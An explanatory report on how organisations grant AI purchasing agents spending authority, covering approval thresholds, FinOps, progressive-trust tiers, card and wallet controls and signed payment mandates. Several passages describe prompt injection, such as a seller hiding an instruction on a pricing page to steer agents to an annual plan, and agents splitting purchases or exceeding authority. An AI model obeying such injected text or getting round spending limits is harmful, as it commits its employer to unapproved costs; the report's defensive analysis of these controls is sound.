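# How organisations let AI systems spend money: progressive trust, approval workflows and FinOps teams

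## How organisations control spending, and what changes when AI spends

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. It can search a supplier's website, fill in an order form, start a cloud server or pay with a card number. Organisations have begun to give agents spending authority, the power to commit the organisation to pay without asking anyone first. Under many proposals, an agent starts with very little authority and gains more as its record improves, an approach called progressive trust. So far, this is discussed more than it is practised. Oliver (2026), in *Agentic FinOps*, reported that most practitioners of FinOps (the joint management of technology spending by finance, engineering and business staff) had not yet adopted agents, partly because nobody could say what an agent was allowed to do.

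Companies have long had controls on who may spend what, but they designed them for people. Most elements of the proposals for AI agents come from these controls.

### Controls for human spenders

The outermost control is the budget. *Budgeting*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, the professional body for people who manage technology costs, defines a budget as the organisation's commitment to fund engineers and product owners at a certain level. It defines a forecast as their promise to deliver some amount of value for some amount of money. Each budget has an owner, who typically also gets a holdback, unallocated money to cover forecasting errors and small overruns. Overspending calls for action as soon as someone spots it.

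A budget caps total spending but doesn't specify who may commit the money. Companies set this out in a delegation of authority, which states who may commit how much. The *Contract approval and signatory authority policy* of W3C, the body that sets web standards, is meant to ensure that only people with the appropriate approval and accountability sign contracts. Companies usually tie the limits to job grade. At Oscar Health, an American health insurer, the manager who owns the relationship with a supplier approves that supplier's invoices. If an invoice exceeds the manager's limit, a second person must also approve it, and the amount determines how senior that person has to be.

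| Grade at Oscar Health | Largest invoice this grade may approve |
|---|---|
| Associate | $1 |
| Manager | $100,000 |
| Senior manager, associate director | $300,000 |
| Director, senior director | $500,000 |
| Vice president, deputy controller | $1,000,000 |
| Senior or executive vice president | $2,000,000 |
| Chief accounting officer, chief financial officer | above $2,000,000 |

The $1 limit for associates effectively means they cannot commit any money. The other limits are judgement calls too. When members of NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, shared their limits anonymously, vice presidents could commit up to $250,000 at one company and $1 million at another. One company required its chief executive to approve spending above $2 million, while another required this only above $20 million. The member from the founder-led company with the $2 million threshold warned that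 low limits risk a bottleneck at the top.

Every line in such a table is an approval threshold, the amount above which a person must approve the spending before the organisation commits the money. The size of a purchase can also determine how much work goes into it before anyone signs. GitLab, a listed software company, asks for no competing bids below $25,000, two bids up to $100,000, and typically five or more above $250,000. Purchases under $5,000 need no purchase order. Its finance staff check that the request fits the budget, only a few employees may sign a contract, and the supplier may not start work until the contract is in place.

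Besides limiting amounts, organisations use segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve and execute the same payment. Someone who can do all three can pay themselves, and nobody else checks their honest mistakes. At the Colorado Community College System, any purchase request above $1,000 needs an initiator and a separate approver. Above $10,000 a vice president must sign, and above $200,000 the system's president must. GitLab applies the same principle to bank details. New suppliers enter their own, because the company's guidelines under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls at listed companies, bar purchasing staff from knowing them.

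When the invoice arrives, someone has to check that the organisation ordered the item and received it. The University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP)'s *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the standard method, in which staff compare the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice, and withhold payment until all three agree. Organisations relax this where it is inconvenient. For recurring monthly charges under a contract, UTEP requires one receipt at the start of the fiscal year and afterwards compares only the order and invoice. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* allows the same two-way check for services and electronic goods, which produce no delivery record. The University of Georgia's *Receiving Job Aid* allows it for orders of goods below $2,500, but requires proof of receipt for services of any value.

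Audit comes last, and it can happen long after the money is spent. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 cases of fraud by insiders for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) and found lower losses and quicker detection where anti-fraud controls were present. This is a correlation, and firms with many controls may differ in other ways. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a digest of the study by the accounting firm Porte Brown, the median scheme ran for 12 months. Schemes detected within six months caused a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. These durations don't apply directly to AI agents, because fraudsters hide what they do and an agent's bad purchases would mostly be visible, but late discovery is still costly. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, emphasised preventive controls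 when it revised its internal-control standards for federal agencies in 2025.

Under these rules, small software purchases get the least checking of anything a company buys. A $40 subscription would need no purchase order at GitLab, fall below the threshold for two signatures in Colorado and leave no delivery record at Rockefeller. This is sensible when people do the buying, because checking takes staff time and the employee who bought the subscription could lose their job over it. AI purchasing agents are likely to start with these same small purchases.

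### Two ways for an agent to spend

Suppose a mid-sized firm has an agent that buys software and cloud capacity. The agent may spend up to $100 on any one purchase and $2,000 in a month. Its average purchase is $40, so the monthly limit covers 50 average purchases. All these numbers are invented.

This agent costs money in two ways. In *How to set spending controls for AI agents*, a guide from the spend-software company Moss, Bollé (2026) argues that finance has to control both. Purchase spending is what the agent pays or commits to others, including for any cloud capacity it orders. Running cost is what it takes to operate the agent, mainly model usage and computing. Suppliers usually bill model usage by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one.

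A single task can involve both a purchase and the cost of running the agent. Suppose an employee of the illustrative firm asks for a licence to a diagramming tool. The agent checks for a spare licence, reads three suppliers' pricing pages, compares the terms, fills in the order and pays $40. It calls the model perhaps 20 times. Each call may carry far more text than the employee typed, because the software adds standing instructions, the task history and any pages the agent has fetched. At 15,000 tokens a call, the task uses 300,000 tokens. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps for AI Overview* uses a sample rate of $5 per million tokens, so those tokens would cost $1.50. The firm's total is $41.50, excluding other computing costs.

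If the checkout page fails and the agent retries all night, after 800 calls it has used 12 million tokens, costing $60, and bought nothing. The $100 purchase limit doesn't stop it because no purchase goes through. If the agent instead pays for the same licence twice, $40 is gone and the token bill barely changes. Bollé's main point, that a limit on one kind of spending does not control the other, is correct. The running cost is also hard to predict even when nothing breaks. Oliver notes that an agent investigating an unusual cost may take five steps or create dozens of tasks before it stops.

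If a firm rents its model from the same cloud provider that sells it servers, the cloud bill includes both an AI agent's model usage and the server capacity it ordered. More often, the two are recorded separately, with model charges under engineering and purchases in the finance system.

### FinOps

FinOps aims to get those departments to look at the same numbers. The FinOps Foundation's *What is FinOps?* defines it, at its core, as financial accountability for technology through collaboration between engineering, finance and business teams. The name combines "finance" and "DevOps", the practice of having software developers and operations staff work as one team.

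The practice took shape in the early 2010s, according to Flexera, as large companies moved to the public cloud and found that their bills now varied with use. Engineers, who had generally needed a purchase request to get a new server, could now rent one in minutes. Storment (2020) wrote in *FinOps Will Drive Efficiency for DevOps* that "Engineers spend company money at will". Finance teams struggled to understand the bill, and leadership had little say in how large it would be. Most of that complaint could be made about AI agents today.

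The FinOps Foundation grew out of customer meetings at Cloudability, a maker of cloud-cost software. It started in February 2019 and had 1,500 individual members when it joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, in June 2020. It says its community now has more than 120,000 people. Its remit has widened from cloud spending to include software subscriptions, licences and data centres.

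Six groups take part: FinOps practitioners, engineering, finance, product, procurement and leadership. Their goals differ. In Microsoft's *FinOps Personas*, for example, engineering wants to deliver faster, while finance wants to budget and forecast accurately. According to the FinOps Foundation, the specialists may form one central team, a committee drawn from several departments, or a small centre with members posted to engineering teams. In a very small organisation, one person may fill several of the roles, according to the Foundation's own *FinOps Personas*. The FinOps team seldom belongs to finance. In the Foundation's 2026 survey of 1,192 respondents, 78% of teams reported to the chief technology or chief information officer, according to CIO Dive.

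"FinOps for AI" means managing what AI costs and what it returns. In the 2026 survey, 98% of respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. "AI for FinOps" means using AI to manage costs of any sort. The FinOps Foundation's *AI for FinOps* lists early uses such as spotting unusual charges and buying discount commitments automatically. Computer Weekly's *FinOps X Foundation* (2025) reported that the advice at the Foundation's 2025 conference was to learn FinOps for AI before trying AI for FinOps. A purchasing agent involves both. Managing the illustrative agent's $1.50 token bill is FinOps for AI, and using the agent to shop for cheaper cloud capacity is AI for FinOps.

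### What changes when an agent decides

Speed is the obvious difference. A purchase request at GitLab takes from five days to more than three weeks. Jamison (2026), in *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend*, points out that an agent can go from instruction to transaction in seconds, which strains controls designed for human action and later review. Jamison runs Extend, which sells spend-management software, so he has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but a simple calculation supports his point. If the illustrative agent needs one minute per purchase, it can spend its $2,000 in 50 minutes. A manager who reads the card statement at the end of the month may learn of it four weeks later.

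Volume makes this worse, because a single $40 purchase doesn't stand out. An employee who misreads the purchasing policy makes one bad purchase and then perhaps hears about it from a colleague, but an agent can apply the same misreading to every request until someone corrects it. Jamison gives the example of a software subscription that renews as usual with a legitimate supplier, although the contract terms have changed or the price has crossed an approval threshold. Unless somebody built the system to notice, the payment clears and nobody finds out before the audit. He also claims that an AI approver would approve an $8.99 Netflix charge that a bored human reviewer would catch, unless someone had told it to check the type of merchant. He is right about systems that check only amounts, but the general claim seems too strong. He cites no test, and a current language model shown the charge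 might well query it.

An agent's behaviour can also change overnight, while a person's usually stays much the same from one month to the next. The model provider may release a new version, or an engineer may edit the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. The FinOps Foundation tells cost managers to watch for prompt changes that double token use and for model switches that change the price. Besides affecting running costs, such changes probably also affect what the agent chooses to buy.

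An agent's model receives suppliers' pages, emails and invoices as text, along with the employer's instructions, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. A dishonest seller can exploit this by hiding an instruction on a pricing page for visiting agents to choose the annual plan, which security researchers call prompt injection. People fall for fake invoices too, but an attacker can privately test tricks on a copy of the agent's model, and a trick that works on one agent will probably work on others that use the same model.

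Finally, nobody can discipline an agent. In a 2024 draft of the GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, management enforces accountability through steps ranging from informal feedback to disciplinary action. These work because people care about their pay and reputation and, in serious cases, about staying out of court. A firm can correct an agent or switch it off, but cannot fine it. Responsibility therefore falls on the people who operate the agent, as Oliver stresses. Bollé would require every agent to have a named human owner, and would take the budget away from any agent without one.

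### Progressive trust

Progressive trust is a scheme in which an AI system's authority rises or falls with its measured performance. It is also called graduated, earned or progressive autonomy. Authority is divided into tiers, each with its own permissions and limits. Moving an agent to a tier with more authority is a promotion, and moving it to one with less is a demotion. Both decisions are based on the agent's track record, which is the logged results of its past actions, including the corrections people made. In Oliver's version for cost management, the agent at first only investigates, and staff test it on past cases where they already know the answer. They then let it propose changes through the existing review process, and finally let it act within limits, one use at a time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers its customers a similar range, from actions that wait for a person's click,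 through automation under preset rules, to what it calls "autonomy with boundaries".

People normally get spending authority with their job rather than by building a track record. On Oscar Health's scale, a newly hired manager may approve invoices of up to $100,000 from the first day. That authority is backed by a hiring process, a salary and the possibility of dismissal. An agent has none of these, so its authority has to depend almost entirely on its track record. The illustrative agent, spending its full monthly allowance, adds about 50 purchases to that record each month.

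## What an organisation grants when it lets AI spend

Before a firm can raise or lower an agent's authority, it has to define that authority in writing. So far the illustrative agent has two limits, $100 per purchase and $2,000 per month. If it spends $90 on a games subscription, it stays within both but buys something the firm never meant to pay for. PYMNTS points out in *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority.

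A full grant of spending authority has seven parts. The terms in the second column are invented for the illustrative agent.

| Part of the grant | Illustrative terms | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per purchase | $100 | One large mistake | Many small mistakes, or a large order in pieces |
| Total per period | $2,000 a month | A runaway series of purchases | $2,000 of bad purchases |
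| Sellers and categories | Ten approved sellers of software and cloud capacity | Payments to strangers | The wrong product from an approved seller |
| Purpose | Employees' requests for their work | Purchases nobody asked for | Genuine but unwise requests |
| Duration | Three months | Use of a forgotten or stolen card | Contracts that outlast the grant |
| Reversibility | Only plans the firm can cancel monthly | Long commitments | A bad plan that nobody cancels |
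| Person who answers for it | The purchasing manager | Nothing directly | Whatever the manager doesn't look at |

The firm has to decide what a spending limit counts. An annual contract billed at $100 a month commits the firm to $1,200, but the card system registers only a $100 payment and approves it. The firm also has to decide what period the limit covers. If a $2,000 monthly limit resets at midnight, an agent that buys one $40 item a minute can spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, for a total of $4,000 in 100 minutes. A limit on spending over any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

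Separate limits can also add up to more than anyone approved. If the firm's agent can spend $200 a month with each of ten sellers, adding an eleventh raises its total limit from $2,000 to $2,200. For this reason Dakota, a payments company, doesn't let customers add a payee to an agent's mandate unless the mandate also has an overall ceiling. The same problem arises when an agent hands part of a task to another agent and both can spend the same $100. The software for running agents described in *Concordat* (2026) solves this by subtracting the second agent's allowance from the first agent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so handing over minus $50 would have raised the first agent's budget by $50. The developers fixed this in the next version.

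Purpose is the hardest part to turn into a rule. The consultancy Okoone's essay *The agent-autonomy question is really an authority question* describes a hypothetical research agent that may spend $10 on a task, with at most $2 going to any one provider. It may buy only research-related services, and its authority expires. Software can check the amounts, the provider and the expiry by comparing values, but deciding whether a market-data feed is "research-related" takes judgement unless somebody has listed the permitted products. A firm can require every purchase to carry the number of an employee's request, but this shows only that a request was made, not that the purchase fits it.

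AWS's payment service for agents limits how long an agent can spend money. A developer opens a session, which AWS's sample code limits to $100 and 60 minutes. According to AWS's reference pages, every session must expire after 15 to 480 minutes, but the spending limit is optional. That seems the wrong way round for a purchasing agent. An agent making one purchase a minute could buy 15 things before even the shortest session ended, and a contract it signed in the fifth minute could bind the firm for a year.

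Cancelling a plan doesn't recover what the firm has already paid, so the reversibility rule limits the loss only if someone notices a bad plan and cancels it. This is the main reason to name a person who answers for the agent, as Bollé also demands, even though the purchasing manager doesn't block payments on the day they are made.

### Capability and permission

None of these terms depends on how capable the agent is. A trainee accountant may be capable of negotiating a $50,000 contract and still have no right to sign it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a framework on this difference for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They rate every AI system twice, for what it can do (C1 to C5) and for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

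| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for each task | Recognises patterns or reasons simply, and returns a result when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
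| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and constraints but don't approve steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies in advance and the agent decides | Runs and adapts whole operations independently |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability. That rating sets the highest autonomy level they may allow, so a system rated C3 can have A3 at most. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, the safeguards, who is accountable and whether people can undo what the system does. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

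One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents, which locate the gap, look for its cause in the job logs and start a job to fill it. Each specialised agent rates C3, but together they pursue a goal through several steps, so the company rated the whole system C4. The company allowed it only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on or waste a lot of computing. A supervisor approves the consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues considered A3 safe enough because staff can check the repairs against the true data and reverse them. A second system, which advises engineers on oil-field equipment, lacks both advantages. ExxonMobil rated it C3 and kept it at A2, where it can only recommend.

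The wasted computing is a spending risk however skilful the agent is, which is a good reason to rate permission separately from skill. Otherwise the evidence for the framework is thin. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at their own company, give no error rates or losses, and leave for later work the question of how consistently different teams assign the levels.

The levels also don't translate directly into amounts of money. At A3, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the harm. The illustrative agent buys $40 monthly plans without asking, but the firm can cancel them, so with a manager watching, the agent fits A3. If it bought a non-refundable annual licence for the same $40 without asking, it would probably be at A4, because the firm couldn't reverse the purchase.

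Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, had earlier defined five levels by the role of the person using the agent:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
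5. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off switch, but nothing else.

When buying a software licence, the operator would compare the suppliers and perhaps have the agent summarise their terms, while the observer would learn of the purchase from the log. The numbers on the two scales don't match. An agent that asks for approval only on purchases above $100 is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but could be at A3 or A4 on ExxonMobil's. So a supplier's claim that its product has "level 4 autonomy" means little unless the supplier names the scale.

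The two groups also differ on how much capability should matter. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a weak agent may work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues agree in passing, but their table still limits a C1 system to A1. For spending, Feng and colleagues seem to be right, because a narrow enough grant can make up for a lack of ability. A bank standing order cannot reason, yet it pays the rent every month without supervision because the payee, the amount and the date are fixed.

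Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. The certificate would apply to a particular model with its prompts, tools and operating environment, and changing any of them could invalidate it. A firm could attach the same condition to its own grants of spending authority.

Finance chiefs seem more willing to take an AI system's advice than to let it act. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reported that 52% of chief financial officers would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let it reallocate budgets.

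### Why a limit in the prompt is not a control

The easiest way to set a spending limit is to write it in the prompt, such as "never spend more than $100 on one purchase". The model will usually comply, but a prompt injection may override the limit because it is only text that the model interprets. Even without an attack, the model may exceed the limit if it fails to calculate that twelve seats at $9 each come to $108. The model also cannot keep to a monthly total unless other software supplies the sum of its earlier purchases.

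*Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting the resources that agents use, calls this kind of instruction soft enforcement, meaning that agents may ignore or exceed the limit. Under hard enforcement, separate software counts what the agent has used and stops it between actions. The proposal uses both. A limit in the prompt is still useful because it saves the agent from attempting purchases that the payment system will refuse.

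Under hard enforcement, the agent can only propose a payment. Software with fixed rules compares the proposal with the grant and either releases the money or blocks the payment. If the limit is $100 and a hidden instruction leads the agent to try to spend $101, the software still blocks it. This works only if the agent cannot change the rules, so an agent with a password to the card settings has no real limit.

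### Cards and wallets

A company card is the most familiar way to do this, because the card issuer can check each charge against the card's settings before paying the seller. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* says companies can restrict Sunrate's card by merchant category, amount, currency, geography and dates, and set it to expire when the task is complete. Sunrate also uses AI to approve compliant payments and pass riskier ones to a person, so its checks may not all be fixed rules. The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable corporate cards for AI agents* describes a separate card for each agent, with caps that nobody can override and a logged reason for every approval or refusal. These are the companies' own claims about new products, and neither article mentions an independent test.

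Card controls have gaps too. An issuer usually sees the seller and the amount but not the item, so it can't tell a diagramming licence from a game sold by the same shop. The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI agent payments* describes a product that lets agents generate virtual cards, which are card numbers with limits set for a specific purpose. If each new card had a $100 limit, the company would also need a limit on total spending across all the cards.

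Digital wallets can give the agent less direct access to the money. Fireblocks, which makes software that companies use to hold digital currencies, offers an agent that pays for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. The agent holds no keys to the money, so it asks Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks applies rules that the customer sets, rather than relying on a spending limit in the agent's code. These rules can include a cap per payment, a cap per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients and an amount above which a person must approve on a phone. AWS also says, in TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*, that its infrastructure enforces the limits on its payment sessions.

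The wallet's balance is itself a spending limit. If the illustrative firm put $500 a week into such a wallet, someone who hijacked the agent could take at most $500 before the next top-up, even if every other rule was wrong. Fireblocks recommends small balances because nobody can reverse these transfers. It also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

An agent's running cost is harder to cap in advance than its purchases. A shop quotes its price before the agent pays, but the exact cost of a model call is not known until the call ends. *Token Budgets* (2026) explains that enforcing a limit therefore means setting aside a cautious estimate of that cost.

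### What a signed mandate proves

A seller can't tell from a valid card number whether anyone authorised an agent to buy a particular item. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to provide evidence of that authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the money, and the companies that handle the payment check it. A mandate is open while it only sets conditions and closed once it names a specific purchase.

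Suppose the purchasing manager of the illustrative firm wants the agent to buy the diagramming licence overnight. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first repeat back what it will buy, and the manager must confirm it. The manager then reads the conditions on a screen that no language model controls and signs the open mandates. During the night, the agent assembles an order and the seller signs it. The agent then fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from its contents, so nobody can substitute another order afterwards. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary fixed code to check the signatures and the manager's conditions. If everything matches, the payment goes through and they issue signed receipts.

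The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount range, a total budget, permitted payees, dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The firm could express much of its grant this way. The budget doesn't reset, so the manager would have to sign a new $2,000 mandate each month. Whoever checks the mandate also has to keep a running total of spending. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

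A valid mandate proves that someone with an authorised key approved these conditions, that nobody has altered them since, and that the purchase meets them. It doesn't prove that the conditions expressed what the manager wanted, or that the licence was worth buying. The firm's delegation of authority determines whether the manager was entitled to commit $2,000. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on. The researchers used their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. AP2 also leaves disputes to others, so the records may show what happened without settling who pays.

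### Twenty permitted purchases

Suppose twenty employees of the illustrative firm each ask for an add-on to the same design software, and the agent buys twenty monthly plans at $100 each. Every purchase is within the limit, the seller is on the list, the requests are genuine and the total just meets the $2,000 monthly limit. A month later, twenty people keep their files in that supplier's format. If the supplier doubles its price, the firm has to pay it or convert all the files. If renewals count towards the monthly limit, the agent can buy nothing else next month. If they don't, the firm's monthly bill can grow by $2,000 every month while the agent stays within its limits.

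This differs from splitting, where a buyer divides one purchase to stay under a threshold. An agent might split a purchase without planning to evade the rule, because it is instructed to fulfil the request and small orders go through. If one employee had asked for a $2,000 package and the agent had bought it in twenty parts, the firm could catch this by adding up the purchases for each request. The firm can't catch twenty separate requests this way.

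Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that payment systems verify transactions, while a company needs to control what those transactions together commit it to. For example, ten permitted purchases may make the company more dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts. Having a person approve each payment wouldn't solve this, because the approver could see the same harmless $100 item twenty times. Thoughtworks wants the check to cover the agent's past purchases as well as the current one, and to count commitments that don't appear as spending, such as exclusivity, renewal obligations and the cost of switching.

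The argument is sound, although Thoughtworks gives no case in which an agent has caused this kind of harm. The argument also applies to people, since twenty employees with company cards could tie the firm to one supplier just as easily. Their purchases would be scattered over twenty expense reports, while the agent's are at least all in one log.

A limit on total spending per seller would help most. If the firm required a person's approval whenever a purchase would take one seller's total for the past 30 days above $500, five of the twenty purchases would go through. The sixth would reach the manager, who could then review all six together. Catching slower spending needs a longer window, because $500 a month to one seller would stay within the limit but add up to $6,000 a year.

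AP2 can limit the total an agent spends with one seller, for example through a mandate with one permitted payee and a $500 budget. None of its standard conditions measures how much a firm depends on a supplier. Developers can add their own conditions if they specify how to evaluate them, but a payment company doesn't know where the firm keeps its files or what moving them would cost. The firm has to check that itself before the agent pays.

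Contract terms can reduce the harm. Monthly plans keep the firm legally free to leave, and requiring the agent to buy only software that exports files in a common format makes leaving cheaper. A fixed cap on any supplier's share of spending would probably go too far, because using one supplier for everyone may be the best choice, and a single order for twenty licences might have earned a discount. But somebody should decide deliberately to rely on one supplier. With about 50 purchases a month, the purchasing manager could sort the log by supplier and read it in a few minutes.

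## Rules for raising and lowering an AI system's limits

The example agent may spend $100 on one purchase and $2,000 in a month. Progressive trust needs rules for raising and lowering these limits, and two designs published in 2026 include such rules. One is from AWS, which also has separate tiers for cost automation. The other, the Digital Apprentice, is from a company called Pheo. Both cover agent actions in general, from changing a database to drafting advice. Neither sets an amount of money, so the dollar limits added here are illustrative.

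### The AWS pattern

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, describes a software design in which a score from 0 to 100 determines what an agent may do. The score is a weighted average of five measures over the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy (25%) means completing tasks correctly. Safety (20%) covers staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools. Consistency (20%) falls when the agent's use of tools drifts from its usual pattern. Compliance (20%) depends on whether the agent reasons before acting and keeps to its guardrails. Efficiency (15%) falls with needless retries and waste. AWS offers the weights as a starting template and gives no formulas for the five measures.

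An action here seems to mean one call to a software tool, since the software scores the outcome after every call. To buy the diagramming licence, the illustrative agent checks for a spare licence, opens three pricing pages, fills in an order and pays, which takes six calls. At that rate, 50 actions cover only about eight purchases. A firm that wants the score to reflect spending should count completed purchases instead, as the examples below do, although this leaves open how much even 50 purchases can prove.

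The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0 to 40 | None | Read and list only |
| T2: Supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify; software flags unusual actions for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Full access; people review only afterwards |

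Every new agent starts in T1, whatever its test results. To be promoted, it must keep its score above the entry level for an entire window of 50 actions. It is demoted immediately if its total score falls below its tier's range, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the software detects a prompt injection.

The entry score is always five points above the bottom of the range. Without this margin, an agent that held a score of 71 for 50 actions would enter T3 and lose its new permissions as soon as it slipped to 70. With the margin, it has to hold 76 to enter and keeps the permissions until its score drops below 71. Two agents that both score 73 can therefore have different permissions, if one entered T3 earlier and the other has not yet reached 76. Explaining the difference to an auditor requires each agent's history as well as its score.

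T1 is a poor starting point for a purchasing agent because it allows only reading and listing. The agent would have to qualify to make purchases on a record that contains none. AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, which documents an open-source system for controlling agents that manage cloud infrastructure, describes a better starting point. A new agent submits real requests, which people grade but do not carry out.

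### Why safety needs its own minimum

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent in T2 scores 98 for accuracy, 60 for safety and 95 for each of the other three measures. Its total is:

0.25 × 98 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.55 × 95 = 24.5 + 12 + 52.25 = **88.75**

This total is well above the 76 needed to enter the range that AWS labels "trusted". If it held for 50 actions, the agent would qualify for promotion based on the total alone. The design prevents this with a safety floor, a minimum safety score that the agent must meet whatever its total is. AWS doesn't publish a number for the floor. If the floor were 80, the agent's safety score of 60 would block the promotion and trigger a demotion, so the agent would drop to T1 instead of rising to T3.

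The floor matters most for entering T3. Safety contributes at most 20 points, so an agent with perfect marks elsewhere and zero for safety would still total 80, which is enough to enter. T4 is harder to enter, because no agent can reach 96 with a safety score below 80. Once an agent is in T4, however, its safety score could fall to 55 before its total dropped below 91, if its other marks were perfect.

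A model can be good at some parts of handling money and bad at others. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting and 24 of the 27 that mainly tested calculation, but only 7 of the 26 that mainly tested resistance to dishonest sellers. Its overall pass rate of 72.5% doesn't show this difference. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to run the models, and they ran each task only once per model.

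*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, deals with the same problem by capping the total score. If security or either of two other critical measures scores 29.9 or less, the total cannot exceed 30. The cap applies only to very low scores, so a safety score of 60 would leave the average unchanged. For spending, a high minimum score seems better.

In the AWS design, the rate at which people reject proposed actions also caps the safety score. If they reject 30%, safety cannot exceed 70. With the floor at 80, any rejection rate above 20% would demote the agent. The firm has to decide whether to calculate the rate from the purchases reviewed or from all purchases. If the purchasing manager reviews five unusual purchases out of 50 and rejects two, the rate is 40% of those reviewed, which caps safety at 60, but only 4% of all purchases, which would cap it at 96. The firm should probably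 also leave out rejections unrelated to the agent, such as those caused by an exhausted department budget. The cap has no effect in T4, because people see the actions only after they have happened.

### Chains of agents

When one agent passes work to another, the AWS design gives the action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. Suppose the example agent reached T3 and asked a T1 agent to place an order. The software would block the order, because T1 agents can only read. It would also block an order that a T1 agent passed to a T3 agent, so an agent can't gain authority by asking a more trusted one to act for it.

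This rule doesn't limit the chain's total spending, because each agent still has its own allowance. *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for AI agents, handles this much as Concordat does, by charging a sub-agent's spending to the budget of the agent above it. A related proposal, *Bounded Agents* (2026), sets ceilings, including on computing cost and irreversible effects, that can only shrink as work passes down the chain.

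AWS reports no results from using its design, so there is no evidence yet that these particular weights, tiers and margins work well together.

### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate tier for each skill. At first the agent only observes people at work. In the sandbox tier, L0, it produces drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In L1 its work can be used, but a person approves each item before it has any outside effect. In L2 it acts alone under monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

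For the illustrative agent, buying software subscriptions and ordering cloud capacity could count as two separate skills. It might buy subscriptions without approval while a person still approved every cloud order, because choosing the right $40 subscription is weak evidence that the agent can work out how many servers a team needs.

The main measure is the correction rate, ρ. For a window W of consecutive outputs in one skill:

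ρ(W) = outputs in W that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in W

If people corrected 3 of 50 purchases, ρ is 6%. Windows used for promotion don't overlap. The latest window, Wₜ, has to meet these conditions:

- **Net improvement:** ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃). The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Low residual correction:** ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed maximum, τ.
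- **Quality check:** at least a share p of the outputs x in Wₜ have Q(x) ≥ q. Here Q(x) is an automatic quality score and q is the lowest acceptable score. This condition applies only if the organisation has a validated scorer.

A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system records that decision. The system demotes a skill without needing anyone's permission when the skill's correction rate exceeds a separate threshold, or when requests become too unlike those the agent has handled before. Weber and Taneja give no values for any of these thresholds.

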